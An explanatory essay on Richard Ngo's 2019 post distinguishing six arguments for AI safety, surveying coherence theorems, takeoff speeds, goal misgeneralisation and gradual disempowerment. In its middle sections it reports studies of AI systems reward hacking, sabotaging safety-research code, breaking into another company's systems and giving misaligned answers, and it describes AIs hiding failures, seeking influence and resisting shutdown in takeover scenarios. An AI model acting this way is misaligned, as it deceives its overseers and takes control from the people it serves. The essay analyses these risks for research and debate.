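# Richard Ngo's "Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety" (2019)

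## The post and the debate it entered

*Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* is a short essay that Richard Ngo, then a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, published in January 2019. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. People who work on it tend to agree that it deserves priority, and Ngo examined their reasons. He separated six arguments for that conclusion, gave each a paragraph or two, and ended with some thoughts on what it means for a field to have so many. He noted that he did not necessarily endorse the arguments.

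Ngo posted the essay on his blog, Thinking Complete, and on 21 January on LessWrong, a discussion site that has carried much of the writing on AI risk. It also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for more technical research. On 23 January he posted a version on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their time and money. The texts are nearly the same, but the copies on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum now open with a later note in which Ngo reports that his views have shifted significantly. The copy on his blog doesn't have this note.

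### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligent AGI does them much better than people. In January 2019 both were hypothetical. That month DeepMind showcased AlphaStar, which won ten of eleven games of StarCraft II against professional players but could only play that game.

Alignment means making an AI system try to do what people intend. This is separate from competence, so an assistant that misreads a map may still be perfectly aligned, and a brilliant one is misaligned if it works towards a goal nobody gave it.

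Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system plans and acts to bring about particular outcomes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". A program that translates sentences into French is only slightly goal-directed, while one that ran a shipping company and found a new route whenever an old one closed would be much more so. The idea has stayed informal. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, on LessWrong, points out that Rohin Shah, who did much to bring the idea into the debate, gave no formal definition.

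Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long it would last and whether progress would come smoothly or in a jump. This matters because a sudden jump would leave people little time to notice that a system was misaligned and respond.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

The occasion for the essay was Beneficial AGI 2019, a meeting that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held in Puerto Rico in the first week of January. Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) describes a two-day technical workshop, followed by a two-and-a-half-day conference for a wider group that included AI researchers and people from economics, law, policy, ethics and philosophy. The institute had run similar meetings in 2015 and 2017, but wanted this one to look further ahead, to AGI.

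The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists Ngo as a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team. He worked mainly on reward modelling, which means training one model to predict people's preferences so that another system can learn from its predictions. Before that, he had analysed approaches to AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The Org's career profile, *Richard Ngo*, dates his start at DeepMind to October 2018, about three months before the conference. In the comments under his post, he called himself a newcomer with a very limited perspective on the field's history. He thanked the DeepMind safety team for its feedback and added that the opinions were his own. By the time of his interview with Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. He has since left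 OpenAI, and the podcast Manifold introduces him as an independent researcher and philosopher.

Ngo was struck in Puerto Rico by how much the attendees' reasons for thinking AI safety important differed. He had noticed a few lines of thought before and taken them for aspects of a single idea, but now he counted at least six distinct ones.

The organisers had surveyed the participants and built a series of panels around the questions that produced the most disagreement: whether to build superintelligence at all, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, whether it would be better for AGI to be conscious, and what goal civilisation should strive for. These questions concern which future to aim for, rather than people's reasons for worrying about AI. Ngo reported no poll on those reasons and did not count who held which, so the variety he describes is one attendee's impression.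 He was well placed to form it, since the participants included Nate Soares, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whom Ngo thanked for explaining what became his second argument, and Shah, who commented on the essay before it appeared.

### The debate in early 2019

By then anyone who had read about AI risk probably knew the version of the case made by the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller. In outline, they argued that a superintelligent system would pursue some goal that did not quite match human values, and that its abilities would grow too fast for anyone to correct it in time. A summary posted in the discussion of *A shift in arguments for AI risk* also describes the early arguments as combining a failure of alignment with a discontinuous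 jump in capabilities. Critics had recently challenged both parts. The economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the jump, while Shah and Eric Drexler, of the Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the picture of a superintelligence as a maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. The debate continued at the workshop. On the afternoon of 3 January Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, presented an alternative in which advanced AI arrives as a broad range of services that perform tasks. That evening Shah and two others debated whether future AGI systems would optimise a single long-term goal. Drexler described his alternative at length the same year in a technical report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Ngo had talked with him several times over the preceding months, and on 12 January he published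 *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), in which he called the ideas important but said he was sceptical of many of the conclusions. His list of six arguments appeared on LessWrong nine days later.

### The six arguments

In Ngo's order, and with his names for them, the arguments run as follows.

1. Maximisers are dangerous: a superintelligent AGI will act as if it were maximising a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number), nobody can write down a function that captures human values, and the AGI will seize control before anyone can correct it.
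2. The target loading problem: even if people knew exactly what they wanted a superintelligent agent to do, they do not know how to make an agent that actually tries to do it.
3. The prosaic alignment problem: AGI that developers build by extending known machine learning methods will come to dominate the economy, competition will punish anyone who slows down to align it, and people will eventually lose the ability to correct its values.
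4. The human safety problem: no person or known institution would reliably use absolute power well over the very long term, so an AI that faithfully carries out even an altruist's values is not enough.
5. Misuse and vulnerabilities: AGI that always does its best to carry out people's intentions could still bring catastrophe, because people may use it to make weapons or entrench a tyranny, and because bugs or hackers may make it fail.
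6. The argument from large impacts: AGI will probably change the world so much that learning how to direct the change could be very valuable, even while nobody knows what AGI will look like.

Ngo split the last of these arguments in two. The weak version (6.1) is that AGI will change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, or more, and so will affect the long-term future. The strong version (6.2) is that AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet, and that the most intelligent species will end up in control.

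Ngo did not claim to have invented the arguments. He traced the first to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the third to a blog post by Christiano, and the fourth to recent writing by Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong. For the weak version of the sixth, he pointed to a 2018 London talk by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Other people had also drawn up lists before him. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong and promoted the post to the site's curated selection, thought the classification useful but would have liked more links to earlier writing, and mentioned Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and a paper on "disjunctive" AI risk. Ngo's contribution was to put the arguments side by side, in his own interpretation of each, and to say that they were distinct.

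Ngo considers the arguments distinct if "you can believe any one of them without believing any of the others". This requires only that a person could accept one and reject the other five without contradiction. Distinct arguments may still share premises, and someone persuaded by one may well be readier to accept another. For example, someone might be sure that engineers will solve alignment and that AGI will do whatever its owners want. That person has no reason to worry about target loading, but might still fear what a dictator would do with AGI (argument 5), or what a kind owner's values would turn into over a million years (argument 4).

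On the EA Forum, a reader, DavidRooke, asked how the arguments would be affected if Drexler were right and advanced AI came as services. Ngo replied that this would heavily weaken arguments 1 and 2, somewhat weaken 3, and leave the others mostly unchanged. A single discovery about how AI develops could therefore greatly weaken some reasons for concern while barely affecting others, which is hard to see if "the case for AI safety" is treated as one argument.

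From the start, Ngo qualified his claim that the arguments are distinct, calling his categories "rather subjective" and acknowledging significant overlap. Most of the arguments, he wrote, come from the first or build on it, especially the second and third. He listed those two separately because he thought each shifted the focus enough. This standard is looser than the one he had just set, since two descriptions of the same problem can differ in focus. In his later note, he grouped the first three arguments and 6.2 under one heading.

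The list runs roughly from the most specific and actionable argument to the most general. To accept the first, a reader has to accept a good deal about how a superintelligent AGI will choose its actions, how quickly it will improve and what it will do to anyone who tries to switch it off. Researchers can work on each of these claims, but each is also a point where the argument can fail. The sixth requires almost no assumptions about what AGI will be like, which makes it harder to refute but gives researchers much less to work on. In the discussion on the Alignment Forum, Wei Dai said that the fourth argument seemed to him more general than the fifth, although he allowed that this was arguable.

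### What Ngo asked of the field

Three months into his job, Ngo's main conclusion was that the AI safety community as a whole was "still confused about the very problem we are facing". He thought this was partly because nobody had made clear which assumptions and conclusions the various arguments shared. As a remedy, he mainly wanted researchers to explain their perspectives more often and to clarify the fundamental ideas in texts that anyone could find. He thought people without a technical background could do much of this work.

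He had two more specific requests. One was for descriptions of deployment scenarios and their threat models. A deployment scenario describes how AGI comes into use: who runs it, how many systems there are, what work they do and who is competing with whom. A threat model describes the steps by which harm would then occur. Each scenario needs its own threat model because the danger changes with the setting. Ngo's argument 1 is about an AI that improves very quickly and takes control for itself. His argument 3 depends on an economy of AIs and a race between the companies or nations that use them. A reliable way to shut down one system could be a safeguard in the first situation but might do very little in the second, where the owners would have strong commercial reasons never to use it.

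The other request was that researchers state which problem their agenda addresses and what has to be true for it to succeed. For example, a method for learning a person's values more accurately would bear directly on the first argument in the list, which depends partly on the difficulty of writing those values down. It would not address the second, which starts from the assumption that people already know exactly what they want, or the fourth, which applies even when an AI has captured an altruist's values and acts on them. A reader who knows only that a team works on "AI safety" cannot tell which of these arguments its work addresses, and two researchers who both use the phrase may be working on problems with very little in common.

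## Maximisers and target loading: arguments about an AI's goals

Set out as premises, the first argument on Ngo's list runs:

1. A superintelligent AGI will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
2. Nobody can write down a utility function that captures human values precisely.
3. An AGI that optimises hard for any other function will seize control and build a future that contains very little of what people value.
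4. The AGI will improve too fast for anyone to notice the mistake and correct it.

### Does intelligence produce maximisers?

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so it prefers a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0, which has an expected utility of 5, to a sure outcome worth 4. People are not very consistent about such choices, so we need an argument for the claim that a superintelligent AGI would be. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives one, which starts from the losses that inconsistent agents suffer.

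Suppose an agent prefers Rome to Vienna, Paris to Rome, and Vienna to Paris, and will pay a dollar to swap its ticket for one it likes better. It starts with 100 dollars and a ticket to Vienna. A trader swaps the agent's Vienna ticket for Rome, then Rome for Paris, then Paris for Vienna, charging a dollar each time. The agent approved of every trade, but it now has the ticket it started with and only 97 dollars. Philosophers call this a money pump because the trader can repeat it until the agent runs out of money.

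John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it maximised expected utility if its preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity rules out circular preferences like the one above. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity means that any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its probability is small enough. Yudkowsky added that strong optimisation should remove any violation of these axioms that leaves the agent worse off and that a human could predict, so a superintelligent AGI would look to us like a maximiser.

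Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* accepts the mathematics but denies that anything alarming follows from it. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 point each time the agent does what it would actually do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps the agent scores 10, the maximum. Even a robot that only twitches its arm is a perfect maximiser in this sense, though it makes no plans and is harmless. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we can't predict what an AGI will do just from knowing that it will be a maximiser.

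Shah's construction works because the axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. Ngo discussed this three weeks after publishing his list, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Suppose a traveller pays 50 dollars to go from San Francisco to San Jose, 50 more to go on to Berkeley, and another 50 to return to San Francisco. If an outcome is a whole history of the world, the traveller may just like going in circles, and no behaviour can count as incoherent. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the trip looks like a waste of 150 dollars. But this definition excludes some ordinary goals, such as wanting at least one person to read your book in each of the next thousand years, because they depend on more than the state of the world at any one moment. Strictly speaking, the traveller also never returns to the same state, because they are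 older and have new memories. Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right and that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour. He later lost confidence in the two definitions, but not in the post's overall argument.

Defenders of coherence arguments can answer that no developer wants a machine whose goal is to go in circles. Grace described three ways the arguments could correspond to real pressures: an agent has a reason to reform its own incoherent preferences, designers and selection procedures that aim at success will favour coherence, and coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. For example, training that rewards results would eliminate a delivery robot that wasted fuel driving in circles, even if its behaviour maximised some utility function.

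*A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a case in which coherence does have content. An agent can move freely between three rooms, cares only about which room it ends up in, and always stays where it starts. Starting in room A, it passes up B, so A must be at least as good as B. Starting in B, it passes up A, so B must be at least as good as A. The same reasoning covers the third room, so staying put is optimal only for an agent that values all the rooms equally and therefore has no meaningful goal. The proof assumes that the world has no uncertainty and that the agent cares only about the final state. If rewards along the way can be chosen freely, Shah's trick works again. The disagreement is therefore about whether advanced AI will care mainly about distant outcomes, which the axioms can't settle because it depends on how people build and train the AI.

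The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument at an earlier step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he defined a coherence theorem as one on which any agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse, by its own standards, than another available one. He found that none of the theorems people usually cite meets this definition. The main gap is completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. If the person were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. No utility function can represent such preferences. A trader could perhaps persuade this person to swap the egg for the album, and then the album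 for the egg minus a dollar. But the person can prevent the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Following this rule never requires them to act against a preference, so an agent can avoid this kind of exploitation without being a maximiser.

One commenter objected that by this standard everyone who talks about impossibility theorems in voting would be making an error too. Thornley replied that he had taken his definition from earlier authors. *A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a more substantial answer. It treats coherence as a matter of revealed preferences, those shown by a system's actual choices. Any system that acts has such preferences, whatever else is going on inside it. That seems right, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule chooses partly on the basis of what it has turned down before, so even though it loses nothing, it may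 look inconsistent to an observer who sees only the current options.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also looked for coherence in existing language models in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions, then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The fit improved with scale, and circular preferences became rarer, with a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models. This gives some support to the idea that more capable systems become more coherent, but the evidence consists of answers to a questionnaire, and a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about.

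In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided the error into a systematic part (bias) and a part that varied from run to run (variance). They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of zero. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, and in several settings the larger models were more incoherent than the smaller ones. An agent that competently pursued the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, so these results count somewhat against the maximiser picture, although the systems studied were far short of superintelligence.

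### Goal-directedness and AI services

Shah replaced utility maximisation with goal-directedness. He rejected the claim that any intelligent agent must be goal-directed, but his objection doesn't apply to the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed agents. Much of argument 1 still holds after this change, because a system that plans well towards some lasting outcome will usually do better if it keeps running and gains resources, even if its preferences violate an axiom or two. But goal-directed systems are no longer inevitable, because designers could choose to build something else.

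Drexler's report on AI services proposes a collection of services that each have a bounded task. His standard example is a superintelligent translator, which might draw on a vast knowledge of the world and still do nothing except translate. One of the services would be developing new services. The collection would then be as general as an AGI and could improve very quickly, without any single agent that rewrites itself or pursues a goal of its own. Drexler thought that AGI agents would offer no compelling value beyond this. He did not think services were inherently safe, since they could empower bad actors or make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

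The opposing argument is that goals are useful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's view that systems with goals will be good at complex real-world tasks. Developers may therefore build them on purpose, or goal pursuit may emerge when they train a system on a hard enough task. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Since then, developers have put a great deal of effort into agents that work for hours without help, and agents have clearly proved worth building. Most of the tasks people give them still have a definite end, though, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to an AI with goals for the far future.

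### From a wrong goal to a loss of control

Ngo gave two reasons for thinking that a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. The first is that human values are complex and fragile, so leaving out one part could spoil the rest. The second is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once somebody optimises hard for it. Bales and colleagues give an example in which developers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing video game. The AI learned to steer in circles, collecting points, and never won the race.

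The reply is that nobody needs to write the function down. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning already produces nuanced behaviour that no programmer could specify, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters. On this view, it could learn human preferences too. Language models have made this reply much stronger, since they can discuss the finer points of moral dilemmas that no one has coded. But a model that can describe human values may not act on them.

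The argument that an AI with a wrong goal would seize control relies on instrumental subgoals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with almost any final goal. Garfinkel doubted this style of reasoning. He said that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but it would be a mistake to predict that engineers will build aeroplanes with open windows. The goals that developers' methods will actually produce matter more than what most possible goals would lead to. Bales and colleagues make a similar point, and add that if there are strong reasons to expect essentially arbitrary goals, proponents should state them more clearly. Some goals also give an AI little reason to seek power, such as wanting only to finish one translation by noon.

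### Fast progress and sudden progress

According to Argument 1, an AI that passes human level would quickly become far more capable, either by improving its own design or by running on much more hardware. Hanson argued against this in a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looks less likely now, and that Christiano has since become the main defender of gradual change. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

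In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He expects this mainly because a somewhat worse AI usually comes before an excellent one. If an AGI could improve itself quickly, a cruder system would already have been doing so more slowly, and the world would have changed before the AGI arrived. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now.

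People in this debate often confuse the question of whether AI progress will be fast with the question of whether it will be discontinuous. Progress is fast if the curve is steep, and discontinuous if the curve jumps, so that a system arrives far ahead of anything before it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only a little higher than the next. The essay also describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

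If progress is continuous, Garfinkel expects relatively competent systems to fail in smaller ways before anyone builds a system whose failure would be catastrophic. Shah used much the same reasoning in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). His extremely rough guess was a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. His estimate also assumes that developers who see a failure will fix the underlying problem and not just patch the symptom. He acknowledged that several of his colleagues would dispute this assumption.

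By two measures, AI progress has been very fast in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. It calls this the model's time horizon. In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR also analysed OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

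Neither result is the jump that argument 1 describes. Time horizons have grown through a series of models that people could test, and the loss figures show a curve that became steeper. But continuous progress is only reassuring if people can react in time. When time horizons grow tenfold in a year, a safety method that takes two years to develop will be ready only once horizons are a hundred times longer than those of the systems that prompted it. Gradualists like Christiano were right to distinguish slow progress from safe progress. The evidence so far supports their view that progress is continuous, but offers little reassurance about its speed.

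### The target loading problem

Argument 2, the target loading problem, would remain even if somebody had worked out what goal an AI should have, because the agent might still learn to pursue a different one. Researchers often use "outer misalignment" for the difficulty of choosing the right training objective, and "inner misalignment" for cases where a system learns a goal other than the one it was trained on. The boat that circled for points is an example of outer misalignment, because its developers rewarded the wrong thing.

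Ngo's example is evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness but produced creatures who want many other things. People enjoy sex, for example, but use contraception. Our ancestors' desires led them to have descendants reliably enough that natural selection couldn't distinguish those desires from a desire for descendants itself. The analogy is limited because evolution had no foresight, while engineers can choose the training situations and test what a system has learned before they release it. But training still covers a finite number of situations, and many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in all of them. These goals would all earn the same rewards, so which one the system ends up with depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

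The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Bales and colleagues describe a related case in which an AI that had learned to collect shields against monsters kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

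Such behaviour is easy to mistake for the "inner optimiser" problem, in which a trained network contains a process that searches for ways to achieve some goal. The CoinRun system may contain no such process. Ngo presented target loading as the more general version of the problem, which avoids having to define what counts as an optimiser. Shah suggested to AI Impacts that networks trained by reinforcement learning are mostly collections of heuristics that happened to go with high reward, and can't be neatly split into an objective and a model of the world. He saw this as a reason to be less confident in the classic arguments. The target loading problem remains, though, because heuristics can also carry over to new situations in ways nobody intended.

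Language models have shown stranger failures than the missed coin. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. When then asked a set of questions unrelated to programming, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the model no longer generalised in this way, even though it was learning to write the same flawed code.

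That experiment was artificial, since no company would train a product this way. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, came closer to ordinary practice. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real exercises from Anthropic where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, and when they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though it still cheated. METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test, and concluded in August 2026 that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring worked.

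None of this means that training usually fails. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained models on people's judgements of which answers were better. Human raters preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The intended behaviour also generalised to some kinds of instruction that were rare in the training data. Hundreds of millions of people now rely on assistants that do roughly what they ask, which would be hard to explain if networks extrapolated from their training at random.

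Developers have no way to confirm that a system has learned the intended goal rather than one that gives the same results in every test so far. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes at length the values that the company wants the models to have, but it generally puts not undermining human oversight ahead of those values, on the grounds that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

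## Gradual loss of influence, human safety, misuse and large impacts

In the prosaic alignment problem, argument 3 on Ngo's list, people lose control without any single moment at which they lose it. Developers build AGI by extending known machine learning methods, and the rest follows in four steps:

1. Soon after AIs reach human level, they become the world's main economic actors. They control the most important companies, earn most of the money, and have so much political influence that people can't agree on limits to their use.
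2. Companies and nations that slow down to align their AIs more closely lose out to those that don't.
3. As AIs pass human level, their decisions become too complex for people to understand or give feedback on, unless someone develops new techniques for this.
4. People can then no longer correct the differences between the AIs' values and their own, and AIs that don't prioritise human values end up with most of the resources in the far future.

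In argument 3, each transfer of control could be legal and could profit whoever made it, and no AI has to escape or seize anything. The argument can therefore persuade people who reject the sudden jump in argument 1. It may not require AIs that act as unified agents, either. In the comments on *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Shah thought that argument 3 plausibly applied to Drexler's AI services too, though less clearly than arguments 4 to 6.

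Ngo added that aligning many AIs with many people is much harder than aligning one AI with one person. Two AIs that each do what their owners want may still come into conflict if the owners want different things.

### Christiano's versions of the argument

Ngo credited the argument to Christiano, and his wording closely follows a November 2016 blog post in which Christiano asked what would happen if people built "prosaic AGI" before they knew how to align it. Christiano imagined an automated company trained to maximise its profit. While the company is weak, the law can govern it and its shareholders benefit. A much more capable one could also make money by extortion or by influencing government policy, and neither its owners nor the police could restrain it. Everyone might agree to use only restricted systems, but then a few defectors could overtake the honest majority. Christiano thought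 people would probably cope, but he still considered the risk unreasonably high. At the time he claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10 per cent. The premise looks much stronger now that scaled-up machine learning has produced all the leading models.

Christiano (2014) described the idea before the term existed. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, he observed that human desires are almost the only force that pushes the future steadily in a particular direction. A company such as PepsiCo can pursue its own goals to some extent, but it consists of people who are legally bound to serve other people. This would change if machines did nearly all the work, including the management. Christiano imagined some fraction of 7 billion people managing machines that did the work of 7 trillion office workers, more than a thousand for each manager. He called this the most speculative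 of his three impacts and the one that coordination was most likely to prevent.

Two months after Ngo's list appeared, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described the process in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at achieving whatever they can easily measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so an automated police force might learn to suppress complaints and hide its own failures. People would notice some of this and improve the measures, until the system became too complex for them to repair. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really would be getting richer, and well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

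The second part adds AIs that seek influence. An AI that wants influence for any purpose has a reason to score well in training, since developers deploy the systems that score well. Its scores therefore don't distinguish it from an AI that wants what its developers want. Such an AI might be useful and well behaved for years, until society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from many systems failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then set off a chain of failures in which these AIs stopped cooperating. Christiano added that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them into acting.

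On the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained why people couldn't simply take back work they had delegated to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs together would be powerful enough to stop them.

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, objected that this is an agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interest. Economists have studied such problems at length. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, co-written by Tom Davidson, explains that they measure the cost to the employer as "agency rents", which gives a way to test how plausible Christiano's scenario is. Everyday experience gives Hanson some support, since people hire surgeons and lawyers whose work they can't judge, and usually benefit. But these clients are protected by courts, professional bodies and rival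 experts, all of which rely on humans. In Christiano's scenario, AIs would also do the checking, so evidence from human agents is more reassuring about the early stages than about the later ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dropped another premise of Ngo's version, that the AIs have the wrong values. They argue that even if each AI were aligned with its designers' intentions, the economy, culture and the state could stop serving people.

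They think these systems serve people fairly well today for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI replaced this work, strikers would lose their leverage, and a state that taxed AI profits instead would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

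The main pressure to make the change would come from competition, since a firm that kept strict human oversight would be slower than one that didn't. Expectations would add to the pressure, because if people stop training for work they think machines will soon do, employers will have few humans left to hire. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and other basic needs. The relative form would be hard to recognise because the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

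It is less clear that weaker incentives would lead to a permanent loss of influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people vote and have working relatives whom the state still needs. No state has ever been able to do without all of its citizens, so we don't know how one would treat them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for depicting a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop reinforcing the danger. He points out that people respond to what they expect to happen, as when a rumour of bankruptcy leads depositors to empty a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore provoke mass movements and social conflict long before AI had made anyone powerless, and the course of events might branch or reverse.

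This is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, but Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance. They expect people to try to protect their economic position through the state and public opinion. They also expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the profits on influencing both. The disagreement is about who would win. Jedlička draws on the history of technology, including weapons, to show that people can resist a technology or redirect it. But in all of these cases, rulers and companies still needed human workers and soldiers. His alternative isn't obviously safe either, since it includes major social conflict.

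A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigibility, roughly an AI's disposition to let people correct it and to help them do so, would solve the problem. A corrigible adviser could warn its users that they were losing influence. But a company that put humans back in charge in response would still have to compete with companies that hadn't.

### Correcting mistakes early

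Even if AI improves gradually and people notice misaligned systems while they are still weak, they may not fix them. Shah gave two reasons in 2019: a flaw may be easy to see but hard to fix, and a flawed system may be "aligned enough" to be useful. For example, an AI bookkeeper might save a firm a million dollars a year but sometimes hide its mistakes. The firm would probably keep it and hire someone to check the accounts. If a more capable successor does the same, the checker may no longer be able to catch it.

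The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained shows how this could happen, because their remedy largely prevented the wider misbehaviour but not the cheating. Shah still expected people to deal with the problem if it arose. He admitted that this expectation rested mostly on a general faith in humanity, and that nobody could explain well why the problem wouldn't occur or how people would fix it.

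How far a careful firm falls behind its competitors depends on how much alignment work slows its growth. For example, two firms might start at equal size and reinvest everything they earn, with the careless one growing by 10 per cent a year. If alignment work reduces the careful firm's growth to 9 per cent, the careless firm will be about 1.6 times as large after fifty years. If it reduces growth to 5 per cent, the careless firm will be about ten times as large. Research that lets firms do alignment work with less loss of growth therefore weakens argument 3, even if competitors reach no new agreement.

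Ngo's argument also assumes that people will fail to coordinate. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This shows that rivals can agree on some measures, but hiring an auditor costs far less than delaying a model, and none of the three main bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI had become law by 4 December. The accord is therefore only weak evidence that companies would keep to a limit if it meant losing their lead.

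### The human safety problem

Argument 4 supposes that alignment succeeds and an AI faithfully carries out the values of a very altruistic person. Ngo's simple reason for worrying even then was that power corrupts, and that morality is closely tied to how people want to appear to others. He also gave a subtler reason. We can treat people as having fairly stable values in everyday life, but not in extreme cases such as addiction or very unusual moral dilemmas. Ngo's most extreme case was running his own brain for a billion years, after which he thought his values would very likely have shifted in ways his present self wouldn't endorse. Yet a good future requires one person, or a succession of people, to keep acceptable values for that long.

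Ngo didn't think values had to stay fixed, and was unsure how much change to accept. But he considered some changes unacceptable, such as coming to care about very few beings or to want one's enemies to suffer as much as possible.

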